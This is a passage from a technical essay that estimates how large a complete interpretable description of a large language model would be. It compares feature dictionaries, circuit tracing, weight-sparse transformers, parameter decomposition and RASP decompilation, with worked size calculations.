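One public dictionary for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active on each token. With 7 bits for each active feature's strength and 14.6 bits to identify the feature, the formula gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activity's 768 numbers directly takes 5,376 bits at the same precision. This comparison favors the dictionary because the dictionary explains only 93% of the variance.

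At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that this would take 13,993 bits per token. Their formula gives about 2,006, and the higher figure seems to come from multiplying by the 7 bits instead of adding them. The ordinary dictionary still takes fewer bits, but the difference is much smaller than the paper reports.

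The same principle determines when a feature should split. Suppose concepts A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. The dictionary can have one feature for each concept, or three features that never occur together, for A alone, B alone, and both. The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average, so a method that rewards only sparsity favors it. Description length, however, depends on how often the concepts occur together. If they are independent, the two-feature version takes 0.94 bits per token and the three-feature version takes 0.95. If they occur together on 8% of tokens, the two-feature version still takes 0.94 bits, but the three-feature version takes only 0.69.

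Ayonrinde and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes, all with the same reconstruction error, on the MNIST handwritten digits. Features in the smallest dictionary were small dots and fragments, while those in the largest resembled whole digits from the training set. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that many digits share. This is encouraging because it suggests that short descriptions can also be meaningful, but digits are a much easier case than language.

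The figures for GPT-2 leave out the size of the decoder because it becomes negligible when spread over enough text. At 8 bits per number, GPT-2's 25,000 writing vectors take 19 megabytes. The dictionary saves 3,971 bits per token, so the total saving exceeds the decoder's size after about 39,000 tokens.

A dictionary that is ideal for describing a large amount of activity can be a very poor choice for a short equivalent program. The program computes the activity itself, so nobody has to send the feature strengths, but it must contain every vector. Expanding K3's dictionary from 34 million to a billion features would add only about 5 bits to the description of each active feature, and would shorten the description of each token if it reduced the number of active features from 300 to below 260. But the writing vectors alone would grow from 0.12 to 3.6 terabytes for one layer.

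### Variables without operations

Even a perfect dictionary would leave out most of the program. It lists the variables in a layer and gives their values for any piece of text, but it has no instructions for computing the values at one layer from those at the layer before. In OpenAI's test, GPT-4's original weights did all of that computation, both before and after the replaced layer. The program still needs the weights file to run, so the dictionary's vectors are an addition to it.

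The missing instructions could be long. If two neighboring layers each had 34 million features, there would be 1.2 quadrillion possible connections between them, and a table with one bit for each connection would take 145 terabytes. Most features presumably affect few others. If each depended on only 100 features in the layer before, and each connection took 25 bits to identify and 4 bits to record its strength, the instructions for all of K3 would take about 1.1 terabytes. The 100 is a guess, and a dictionary provides no way to check it.

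Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of the field in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They write that researchers have learned a great deal about what networks represent but little about how the parameters compute with those representations. Their method splits up the weights instead of the activations, while the transcoders that McDougall and colleagues released alongside their dictionaries imitate the computation inside a layer.

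## Circuits found one behavior at a time

A dictionary lists a model's variables, and a circuit adds the operations that produce one behavior. A circuit is made up of the features or components involved and the connections between them, called edges. Researchers have extracted circuits for single prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and circuits for simple coding tasks from small models that OpenAI trained to have few connections. If a program had one such circuit for each of a model's behaviors, its list of edges would take up between 0.7 megabytes and 0.7 terabytes. The range is wide because nobody knows how many behaviors a model has or how much their circuits overlap.

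### Tracing one prompt

A transformer has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) process the information at each token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features stand in for the layer's computation. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones:

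aᵢ = JumpReLU(Eᵢ xᵢ)

ŷⱼ = Σ Dᵢⱼ aᵢ, summed over all layers i up to j

Here xᵢ is the residual stream at layer i, Eᵢ holds the vectors that detect features, and aᵢ is the list of feature strengths. JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero. Dᵢⱼ holds the vectors that layer i's features write to layer j, and ŷⱼ is the predicted MLP output.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers, with about 235 active on each token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Such a transcoder is a poor substitute for the MLP layers when it runs on its own. When the best one replaced those layers in an 18-layer research model, the top choice matched the original model's on only 50% of prompts. The test left out easy tokens, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 79% for the smallest rounded copy of K3 in Unsloth's table.

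For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues get an exact match by borrowing from the original model. They build what they call an attribution graph:

1. They run the model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. They then hold these patterns fixed.
2. At every layer and token, they add an error node that makes up the difference between the transcoder's output and the model's.
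3. They calculate the edges. With attention fixed, each feature's effect on the next is its strength multiplied by a constant, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.
4. They prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

A node's influence on the output is the sum of the contributions from every path between them. Each path contributes the product of its edge weights, after the weights into each node are made positive and scaled to add up to 1. For example, if one feature supplies 60% of the input to the output node, and the word "Dallas" supplies half of that feature's input, "Dallas" has an influence of 30% through that path.

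The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and all but one in 500 edges, leaving hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and reduces the explained share of the behavior by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues score a graph's completeness by how much of the input to its important nodes comes from features in the graph. For one invented acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 scored 0.70, and one with 27 scored 0.58.

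Researchers then group similar features by hand. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, prompted Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku's output changed to "Sacramento". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so even this simple answer has more than one cause.

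### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say even these successes cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An experienced person needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, and longer to test it. Anthropic says the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. At two hours each, 100,000 behaviors would take 100 person-years, and a billion would take a million person-years, 500 times the labor that went into Cyc.

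Many of the failures come from holding attention fixed. If a passage mentions Aunt Sally and the word "Aunt" appears again later, Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the first "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added this information by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features.

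Others can now apply the method to open models, using the software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations. Training the transcoder takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 chip.

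### A circuit small enough to write out

Researchers can also train a model whose parts are less tangled from the start, rather than untangle an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. An edge in these models is a single nonzero weight. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.

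The researchers tested sparse and ordinary models on 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could reach a loss of 0.15 with every other node frozen at its average value over the training text. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%, if the loss is in nats. At a comparable pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models. Removing a circuit's nodes and leaving the rest intact badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

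One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the value of the second. As a program, it looks roughly like this:

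```
for each token t so far:
    quote[t] = 1 if t is (" or (' else 0
    kind[t] = 1 if t is (", -1 if t is (', else 0
total = sum of exp(6 * quote[t]) over all t
score = sum of kind[t] * exp(6 * quote[t]) over all t, divided by total
predict ") if score > 0, otherwise ')
```

The 6 is an illustrative value for the strength of the trained weights. In a 20-token passage with one opening double quote, the quote token gets 96% of the attention and the score is +0.96. The listing takes about 270 bytes, roughly four times the size of nine edges at 58 bits each.

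A second circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute the average, and found that the model does fail on long nested lists. Dilution also caused failures in ordinary models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment cause errors in the circuit's model too. These circuits pass the readability test suggested earlier, because a person can use them to predict behavior that nobody has yet observed.

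However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they don't expect such models ever to reach the frontier. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps to translate between the two at each layer. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close with the other type of quote. But explaining a model like K3 this way would require training a sparse copy that needs far more computation than K3 itself.

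### Multiplying behaviors by edges

A rough estimate for a whole model is

total edges = behaviors × edges per circuit × share not reused

where the last factor is the share of a circuit's edges that no earlier circuit on the list already contains. To record an edge, a program has to identify two features and give the connection a strength. With 30 million features, each address takes log₂(30 million), or 24.8 bits. Two addresses and an 8-bit strength come to about 58 bits.

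| Behaviors | Share not reused | Total edges, at 100 per circuit | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 100,000 | 0.7 MB |
| 100,000 | 100% | 10 million | 73 MB |
| 1 billion | 1% | 1 billion | 7.3 GB |
| 1 billion | 100% | 100 billion | 0.73 TB |

Written as readable code with one edge per 40-byte line, the shortest list would take 4 megabytes and the longest 4 terabytes. All of these estimates are extrapolations. K3 might need a much larger dictionary than Haiku's, but the longer feature addresses would make little difference to the size. With the 3.2 billion features assumed for K3 earlier, each edge would take 71 bits instead of 58.

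The figure of 100 edges per circuit is a guess. It is well above the 9 and 4 edges in the two small circuits, but Gao and colleagues chose those for their apparent simplicity. It is also far below the tens of thousands of edges in a pruned attribution graph. With 20,000 edges per circuit, every size in the table would be 200 times as large, and the longest list would take up 145 terabytes. A losslessly compressed K3 would fit into about 1.42 terabytes, so at least 99% of that list would have to be redundant.

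### What counts as one behavior

"Closing a string" could be one behavior, or one for each kind of quotation mark, or one for each programming language. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose a natural unit, the quantum. It is an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill, such as a fact or an algorithm, that a model has either learned or not learned. (The name has nothing to do with rounding weights.) They assume that some quanta are useful much more often than others, and that the k-th most common one helps with a share

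pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

of predictions, where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. If a model learns quanta in order of usefulness, the avoidable part of its loss after learning n of them is proportional to n^−α.

This would explain why loss falls smoothly as models grow even though some abilities appear suddenly. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on an artificial dataset of 500 tasks whose frequencies followed such a power law. The networks learned most tasks abruptly, at different model sizes, while the average loss fell smoothly. However, they had built the dataset to have this structure. In real language models, the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes, which suggests that most predictions draw on several quanta at once. A quantum would then be a smaller unit than an attribution graph, which includes everything that contributed to one token.

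The formula gives a rough count for K3. Suppose a model must encounter a quantum 1,000 times to learn it, the same threshold used earlier for rare concepts. The rarest quantum K3 learned would then help with one token in ten billion. Setting pₙ to that frequency, and α to the 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured on the Pythia models, gives n of about 165 million. If 100 encounters were enough, n would be 1.4 billion.

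Both figures are near or above the top of the assumed range, but they are probably too high. The measured exponent describes the total loss, and the exponent for its avoidable part must be larger. If that larger exponent were 0.3, the count for 1,000 encounters would fall to 17 million. Another reason for caution is that the quanta model, according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), predicts well how loss depends on the number of parameters but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still bases a scaling law for limited data on the quanta idea.

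The number of quanta a program needs also depends on how much loss is acceptable. A program with only the most common tenth of the model's quanta would have 21% more avoidable loss than the model if the exponent is 0.083, and twice the model's avoidable loss if it is 0.3.

There could be well over a billion behaviors, because a quantum can be a single fact, and Wikidata alone has 1.65 billion statements. Most facts presumably need far fewer than 100 edges of their own, since a model can look up many of them in the same way. At 2 bits per parameter, a model of K3's size could hold 0.70 terabytes, about the size of the longest edge list in the table. If there were many more than a billion behaviors, their circuits would therefore have to be smaller or share more edges.

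### How much circuits share

The best evidence of reuse comes from arithmetic. One Haiku feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues also found it active in a table of costs, a list of astronomical measurements and academic citations. In one citation, Haiku has to predict the year that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out, which was 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, and its last digit again comes from adding 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead.

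Features can be reused very heavily within a narrow domain. The 18-layer model has 2,931 features that are prominent on two-digit addition, which has 10,000 possible prompts. If 88 features are active at the end of each prompt, which is that model's average on other text, each feature is used about 300 times, and only 0.3% of the uses would involve a new feature. The proportion of new edges would be higher, because two circuits can share a pair of features without sharing the connection between them.

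Features are shared less between prompts in different languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found 27 features that seemed multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were in all three pruned graphs. Each graph also had features specific to its language.

The dictionary can hide reuse. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none because of feature splitting, which got worse as the transcoder grew. Splitting can make one shared edge appear as several unrelated ones. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the generalization they measure as a lower bound, so the true share of reused edges could be larger than the graphs suggest.

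Sparse models should make reuse easier to measure, because each edge is an actual weight. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models, but that one weight can contribute differently to many circuits. Reusing a weight saves space in a program meant only to be short, but may not save space in a readable one if the weight needs a separate explanation for every circuit.

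### What a prompt template leaves out

Both teams find circuits by running a model on particular prompts, so the circuits can omit anything that the prompts hold constant. The prompts in the string task always stop where the string ends, so the circuit only determines which of two kinds of quotation mark to use, not when a string should end. The program above would also fail to select a quotation mark if the text contained an earlier string with the other kind of quotes, because the two signals would cancel.

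The string task uses nine of the 41 edges that connect its circuit's four main components to the rest of the network. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges, while the simplified circuit has four. Gao and colleagues also left out some apparently redundant components with another 1,217 edges. Many of the unused edges presumably matter for other inputs, so a program made only of template circuits would lack them unless its list of behaviors covered those inputs.

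The testing method can make this worse. A common technique, activation patching, swaps activity between two prompts that differ in one detail and records which parts of the model change the answer. In one of OpenAI's tasks, the model has to store whether a variable is a set or a string. The variable's name is the same within each pair of prompts but differs between pairs. Patching therefore misses the part of the circuit that tracks the name, which the model needs to identify the variable in question. Gao and colleagues freeze nodes at their average over all training text partly to avoid this problem.

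Attribution graphs have a similar gap because they normally include only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for a familiar name suppress them. A correct answer depends on that suppression, but the suppressed features don't appear in the graph unless a researcher adds them. A complete program would need to include the connections that suppress them too.

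### The dictionary behind the edges

An edge list refers to features by number, so a runnable program also needs the features' definitions. The shortest list in the table is too short for the assumed dictionary of 30 million features, because its 100,000 edges could connect at most 200,000 of them. If every feature needs at least one incoming and one outgoing edge, the list must have at least 30 million edges, which would take about 0.2 gigabytes.

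The definitions would take up far more space. In a model with K3's 93 layers, a cross-layer feature would have one detecting vector and an average of 47 writing vectors. With 7,168 numbers per vector and 4 bits per number, 30 million features would need 5.2 terabytes, more than three times the size of the K3 download. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that all features might share the same transformations between layers. Each feature would then need only two vectors, for a total of 215 gigabytes plus the shared transformations. The program would also need K3's attention layers, which the transcoder doesn't replace.

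A program that includes the vectors could do without much of the edge list, because it could calculate the direct connection between two features as the product of one's writing vectors and the other's detecting vector. But this calculation gives nearly every pair of features some connection, including many pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call these accidental connections interference. Even among the strongest one in a million positive connections they sampled, a significant share linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text. A readable program would therefore need both the vectors and a list of which connections matter.

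Weight-sparse models don't need a separate dictionary, because every node is defined by its edges, which lead back to the input tokens. The number of edges is the number of nonzero weights, however many behaviors they produce. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording its position takes about 11 bits and its value another 8, so a model with ten million nonzero weights would fit in 24 megabytes. OpenAI's models also have an ordinary table that scores every possible next token given only the current one. This table has 4.2 million entries with their vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, but would have 25.6 billion with K3's vocabulary of 160,000.

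## A small language model split into ten thousand parts

Dictionaries and transcoders add new vectors to a model that still needs many of its original weights. Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into parts that add up to the original, so the parts could replace the weights file. In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues, a team led from the interpretability company Goodfire, decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 parts, of which around 200 matter for any one token. The parts together contain about as many numbers as the original weights. If this result extrapolates that far, K3 would have between 400 million and 1 billion such parts.

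### From whole networks to rank-one pieces

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) points out that describing a network neuron by neuron would be perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and that many neurons do several unrelated things. The paper looks instead for parts that add up to the network's weights. Each part should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, for example, one part should hold that fact, even if the fact is spread over several layers. Deleting that part should change the output only where the fact is relevant.

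They try to minimize mechanistic description length, the number of bits needed to describe the parts in use on one input, averaged over the training data. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), found the right parts in three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew in advance. But each part had as many weights as the whole network, so splitting a network with 28 million weights into 10,000 parts would take 280 billion numbers.

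Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, call APD impractical because of its computing cost and its sensitivity to settings. Their replacement, SPD, splits each weight matrix W into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each subcomponent consists of two vectors, U and V. It takes the dot product of the incoming activity and V, then adds that multiple of U to the matrix's output. If V is (1, −1) and U is (2, 3), an input of (5, 1) gives 4, and the subcomponent adds (8, 12) to the output. V resembles a feature's detecting vector and U its writing vector, but the outer products of each U and V must also sum to the original matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which makes it possible to separate mechanisms in superposition.

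### Testing what the model can do without

The 2026 method is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It uses the same rank-one pieces, plus one remainder term for each matrix that makes the sum exact and that training pushes toward zero. A second network estimates the causal importance g of every subcomponent for every token. An importance of 0 means that removing the subcomponent, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged, and 1 means that it has to stay. To test these estimates, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

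m = g + (1 − g) r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0.25, the mask can take any value from 0.25 to 1. VPD trains the subcomponents and the second network together, to keep the masked model's predictions close to the original's while making the importances as small as possible.

If the test only deleted everything unimportant and checked the output, a decomposition could pass perfectly by having one part for each training passage, built to reproduce the right output and marked as important only for that passage. This would be a lookup table with no information about how the network works. Letting r vary rules this out, because parts made for other passages may then be switched on too, and they would ruin the output. It also means that if one subcomponent adds 5 to some number and another subtracts 5, both count as important, although removing both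 would change nothing.

The requirement matters to anyone who wants a complete program. If the parts that explain one prompt still work when the parts for other prompts are switched on, researchers can study prompts separately and combine the explanations.

There are far too many combinations to test them all. SPD drew the values of r at random, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that this can miss combinations that make the predictions worse than guessing. VPD therefore also uses gradient ascent to search for the values of r that do the most damage, and trains against those. But an unlimited search would be unfair. Suppose that 10,000 idle subcomponents each randomly add 0.01 or −0.01 to some number. With all of them on, the total is typically around 1 in size, but a search that removed only the negative ones would leave about 50. In evaluation, the search therefore has to use the same values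 of r for every passage in a batch, so that they can't be fitted to the accidental noise in a single passage.

VPD also penalizes frequent use of a subcomponent. One that is important on half of all tokens gets a larger penalty than two that are each important on a quarter of them get combined. Without this penalty, the method would not favor separating two unrelated mechanisms that fit into a single rank-one piece. Some subcomponents still seemed to do two unrelated jobs.

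### How well the parts reproduce the model

The model has four layers and a width of 768. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on The Pile, a large public collection of text. They decomposed 24 matrices with 28 million weights in total. They did not decompose the embeddings, the table that converts tokens to vectors and back, which contains the other 39 million weights. VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents but used only 9,972, including 3,709 in the first layer and 848 in the second. On average, 205 subcomponents had any importance for a given token.

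VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents at every capacity tested, from half to four times that of the main run. This count includes only subcomponents active at least once in a million tokens, which is why it is below 9,972. Because the count hardly depends on capacity, it is better evidence about the model than the size of a feature dictionary, though the exact figure varies with the activity cutoff.

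The table shows the loss with different subcomponents switched on and the remainder terms left out.

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All 38,912 | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones partly on, at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

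The loss in the last row is 0.31 above the original model's, or 0.45 bits per token if the loss is in nats. Recovered compute falls steeply partly because the model trained on 52 billion tokens, about 780 per parameter. Its loss was barely improving by the end, so a rise of even 0.01 cancels the improvement from a large share of the training. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their 8% to 27% with the 10% for a single layer of GPT-4, but they warn that the comparison assumes both models were about equally close to compute-optimal.

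Long searches can find combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that break the decomposition. After 20 steps of search, the KL divergence from the original was 1.2 bits per token, again assuming nats in the source. It was 5.5 after 80 steps and 36 after 160. Giving all 50,277 tokens equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 15.6 bits, so the worst combinations move the output further from the original's than uniform guessing would. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want perfect robustness, because of the noise problem, but they don't know how much is enough. An equivalent program could avoid these failures by keeping every part switched on, so the weakness mainly affects people trying to understand the program, who need to know which parts they can safely ignore.

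### One circuit and one edit

Many subcomponents have an obvious role. One in the second layer's attention responds to the word "it", and another to words about position in time. Two more in that layer, which are active on nearly every token, work across several attention heads to make the model attend to the previous token. In a test where a language model had to pick out the one example that didn't activate a part from several that did, subcomponents did about as well as transcoder features.

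Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction under adversarial masks, and found one with 150. In one of the two strongest pathways, the first layer responds to "princess", and the last layer's attention carries a female signal forward to the position of "lost". Removing one subcomponent at the end of this pathway changes the model's top prediction to "his". In the other, the third layer detects that "lost" is a verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

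Without the adversarial search, the same procedure gives six subcomponents, nearly all from these two pathways. With only those six, the probability of "her" is 0.895, higher than in the model itself. Under adversarial masks it falls below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the set of 150. The six are enough to produce "her", but they leave out whatever suppresses competing predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues think most published methods for finding circuits have this weakness. If other circuits are also too small by a factor of about 25, the 100 edges per behavior assumed earlier would be far too few.

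A second prompt, "The prince lost", needed 160 subcomponents, of which 95 were also in the first set at the same positions. The other 65, or 41%, were not, even though the two prompts are nearly identical. That share has to fall quickly as more prompts are added, because at 65 new subcomponents per prompt, about 150 prompts would use all 9,972 subcomponents.

The team also edited the model by hand. They found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but hardly respond to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the 768 numbers of one subcomponent's writing vector U with a multiple of the vector for the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

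Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the edit's side effects as about as low as those of fine-tuning, though a gap in performance remains. In the full results, a small correction to the same matrix did better than the edit when trained on 947 examples. When trained on ten, the correction did less damage than the edit on nearby text but more on text in general. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked a favorable case. Still, this one part passes the readability test, since the edit had the effect they predicted.

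### Adding up the numbers

An attention matrix in this model is 768 by 768, so each of its subcomponents contains 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers. An MLP matrix is 768 by 3,072, so each of its subcomponents contains 3,840. The 9,972 subcomponents in use therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on how many are in each type of matrix, compared with 28.3 million weights in the matrices they describe.

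The second layer allows a closer estimate. It has 386 subcomponents in its attention matrices and 462 in its MLP matrices, with an average of 2,791 numbers each. This reduces the layer from 7.1 million weights to 2.4 million numbers, but it has by far the fewest subcomponents of the four layers. If the other layers had the same mix of attention and MLP subcomponents, the total for all four would be 27.8 million numbers, almost exactly the number of weights.

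Even that total may be too low for a working program. The 82% result comes from all 38,912 subcomponents, which hold 121 million numbers, more than four times the number of weights. The unused subcomponents presumably contain leftover bits of the matrices that rarely affect the output, but none of the tests ran the model with only the 9,972 used ones switched on.

The decomposition reduces how much of the program each prediction uses. At the same average size, the 205 active subcomponents hold about 570,000 numbers, or 2% of the weights. Given the full list of subcomponents, identifying each active one takes log₂ 9,972 = 13.3 bits, or about 2,700 bits per token. Bushnaq and colleagues use a similar count when they group subcomponents into larger units, but they leave out the bits needed to describe the list itself. As with feature dictionaries, that list accounts for nearly all of an equivalent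 program's size.

Identifying the 205 parts that matter for a token also requires the second network, which estimates importance. Based on its published dimensions (eight layers with a width of 2,048, 27,648 inputs and 38,912 outputs), this network has about 540 million parameters, 19 times as many as the weights it helps to explain. A program can run without it, but a program that also shows readers which parts matter for each token would have to include it, unless someone finds a much smaller way to do the same job.

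### Extrapolating to K3

We can scale the small model's count up to K3 in two simple ways. The first assumes the same number of weights per subcomponent. The small model has one subcomponent in use for about every 2,800 decomposed weights, so K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would give about 1 billion subcomponents. The second accounts for matrix size, because a subcomponent of a larger matrix holds more numbers and may do more. K3's expert matrices are 3,584 by 3,072, so each rank-one subcomponent would hold 3,584 + 3,072 = 6,656 numbers. If the subcomponents together hold as many numbers as the weights, as they roughly do in the small model, K3 would have 2.8 trillion ÷ 6,656, or about 0.42 billion subcomponents.

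| Rule | Parts | Numbers they hold | Size at 4.25 bits each | One 40-byte line per part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One part per 2,800 parameters | 1 billion | 6.7 trillion | 3.5 TB | 40 GB |
| Parts grow with matrix width | 0.42 billion | 2.8 trillion | 1.5 TB | 17 GB |

The last column gives the length of a commentary that describes each part of the program in one line. The commentary would be between a fifth and half as long as Google's repository in 2015. The program itself would be at least as long as the K3 download.

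K3 is about 40,000 times as large as the model behind these figures, and 100,000 times as large as the portion that VPD decomposed. The extrapolation relies on that single model, so no trend supports it. The ratio also varies within the model, from one subcomponent per 1,900 weights in the first layer to one per 8,300 in the second, which would give K3 between 0.34 and 1.5 billion subcomponents. If K3 was trained on ten trillion tokens, as assumed earlier, it had fewer than 4 tokens per parameter, compared with 780 for the smaller model, so it may have learned less per weight.

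Having to follow only the parts that matter for one prediction might not help a reader much at this scale. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token. If 2.1% of the parts in those parameters mattered, as in the small model, one prediction would involve 300,000 to 800,000 parts.

In their announcement, Bushnaq and colleagues call the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". One obstacle is the amount of computation required. Training the importance network alone took about twice as much computation as training the model it was meant to explain, by the usual count of six operations per parameter per token. Another obstacle, raised by a commenter on the announcement, is that VPD separates mechanisms by when they are used, and the most important ones, such as those for planning or deception, might be active on a large share of tokens. According to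 the reply, VPD did find two subcomponents for attending to the previous token even though they are nearly always on, but it would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer that were all active on every token.

### Which description should be short

To explain the computation, one has to describe what the subcomponents do together as well as list them. Bushnaq and colleagues drew graphs of how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a given prompt, but nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph without the model. One reason is that MLP layers have a nonlinear step between their two matrices. With ReLU, for example, if one subcomponent sends 3 to a neuron and another sends −2, the neuron outputs 1. Applying ReLU to each input separately would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3. This model uses a smoothed version of ReLU, which has the same problem.

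Feature dictionaries aim for a short description of the model's activity on each input, and VPD aims for a short description of the parameters that matter on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want a short description of the computation, and they regard VPD's objective as only a stand-in for that. They say the field has no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

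Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a measure for the whole explanation. They treat a model as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, where each box is a component that does some calculation. The compositional description length is then

L = L(wiring) + Σ L(component) + L(interpretation)

The first two terms are the bits needed to write down the diagram and the contents of every box. The third is the number of bits needed to relate those contents to ideas the reader already has.

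The paper's worked example is a linear classifier that takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colors. Each parameter counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire as 16. As a single box, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. A version with three boxes, in which the animal and color calculations share an intermediate result, takes 1,824. Cutting the wire that carries this result to the color box reduces the total to 1,744 and leaves two separate calculations. Two linear boxes in a row can be merged, so replacing the two animal boxes with one saves 72 parameters, a box and a wire, which reduces the total to 1,136 bits.

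By this measure, VPD has not clearly shortened the first two terms, since the parts contain about as many numbers as the matrices, and their interactions at the nonlinear steps still have to be described. VPD would be an improvement only if 10,000 small parts are so much easier to interpret than 24 large matrices that this outweighs any extra wiring. That depends on the third term, which varies with the reader and which Gauderis and colleagues don't measure. They suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people tend to find readable, such as sparse connections. Shorter descriptions would then be more readable, but only because the code was chosen that way.

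## Small transformers turned into complete programs

Parameter decomposition gives a list of a model's parts, but calculating their combined effect still takes the original network. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) wrote out the whole computation of very small transformers as programs. Each transformer does one simple task, such as sorting numbers or matching brackets, and most of the programs have fewer than ten lines. But line counts are a poor guide to a program's length, because a single line can refer to a table. With K3's vocabulary, one such table would take up 12.8 gigabytes.

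### A language built from a transformer's operations

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) in 2021. It is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer's layers. Each variable holds one value per input position, and each line acts on all positions at once, so the same program works on ten tokens or a hundred, whereas a circuit usually fits only one prompt template.

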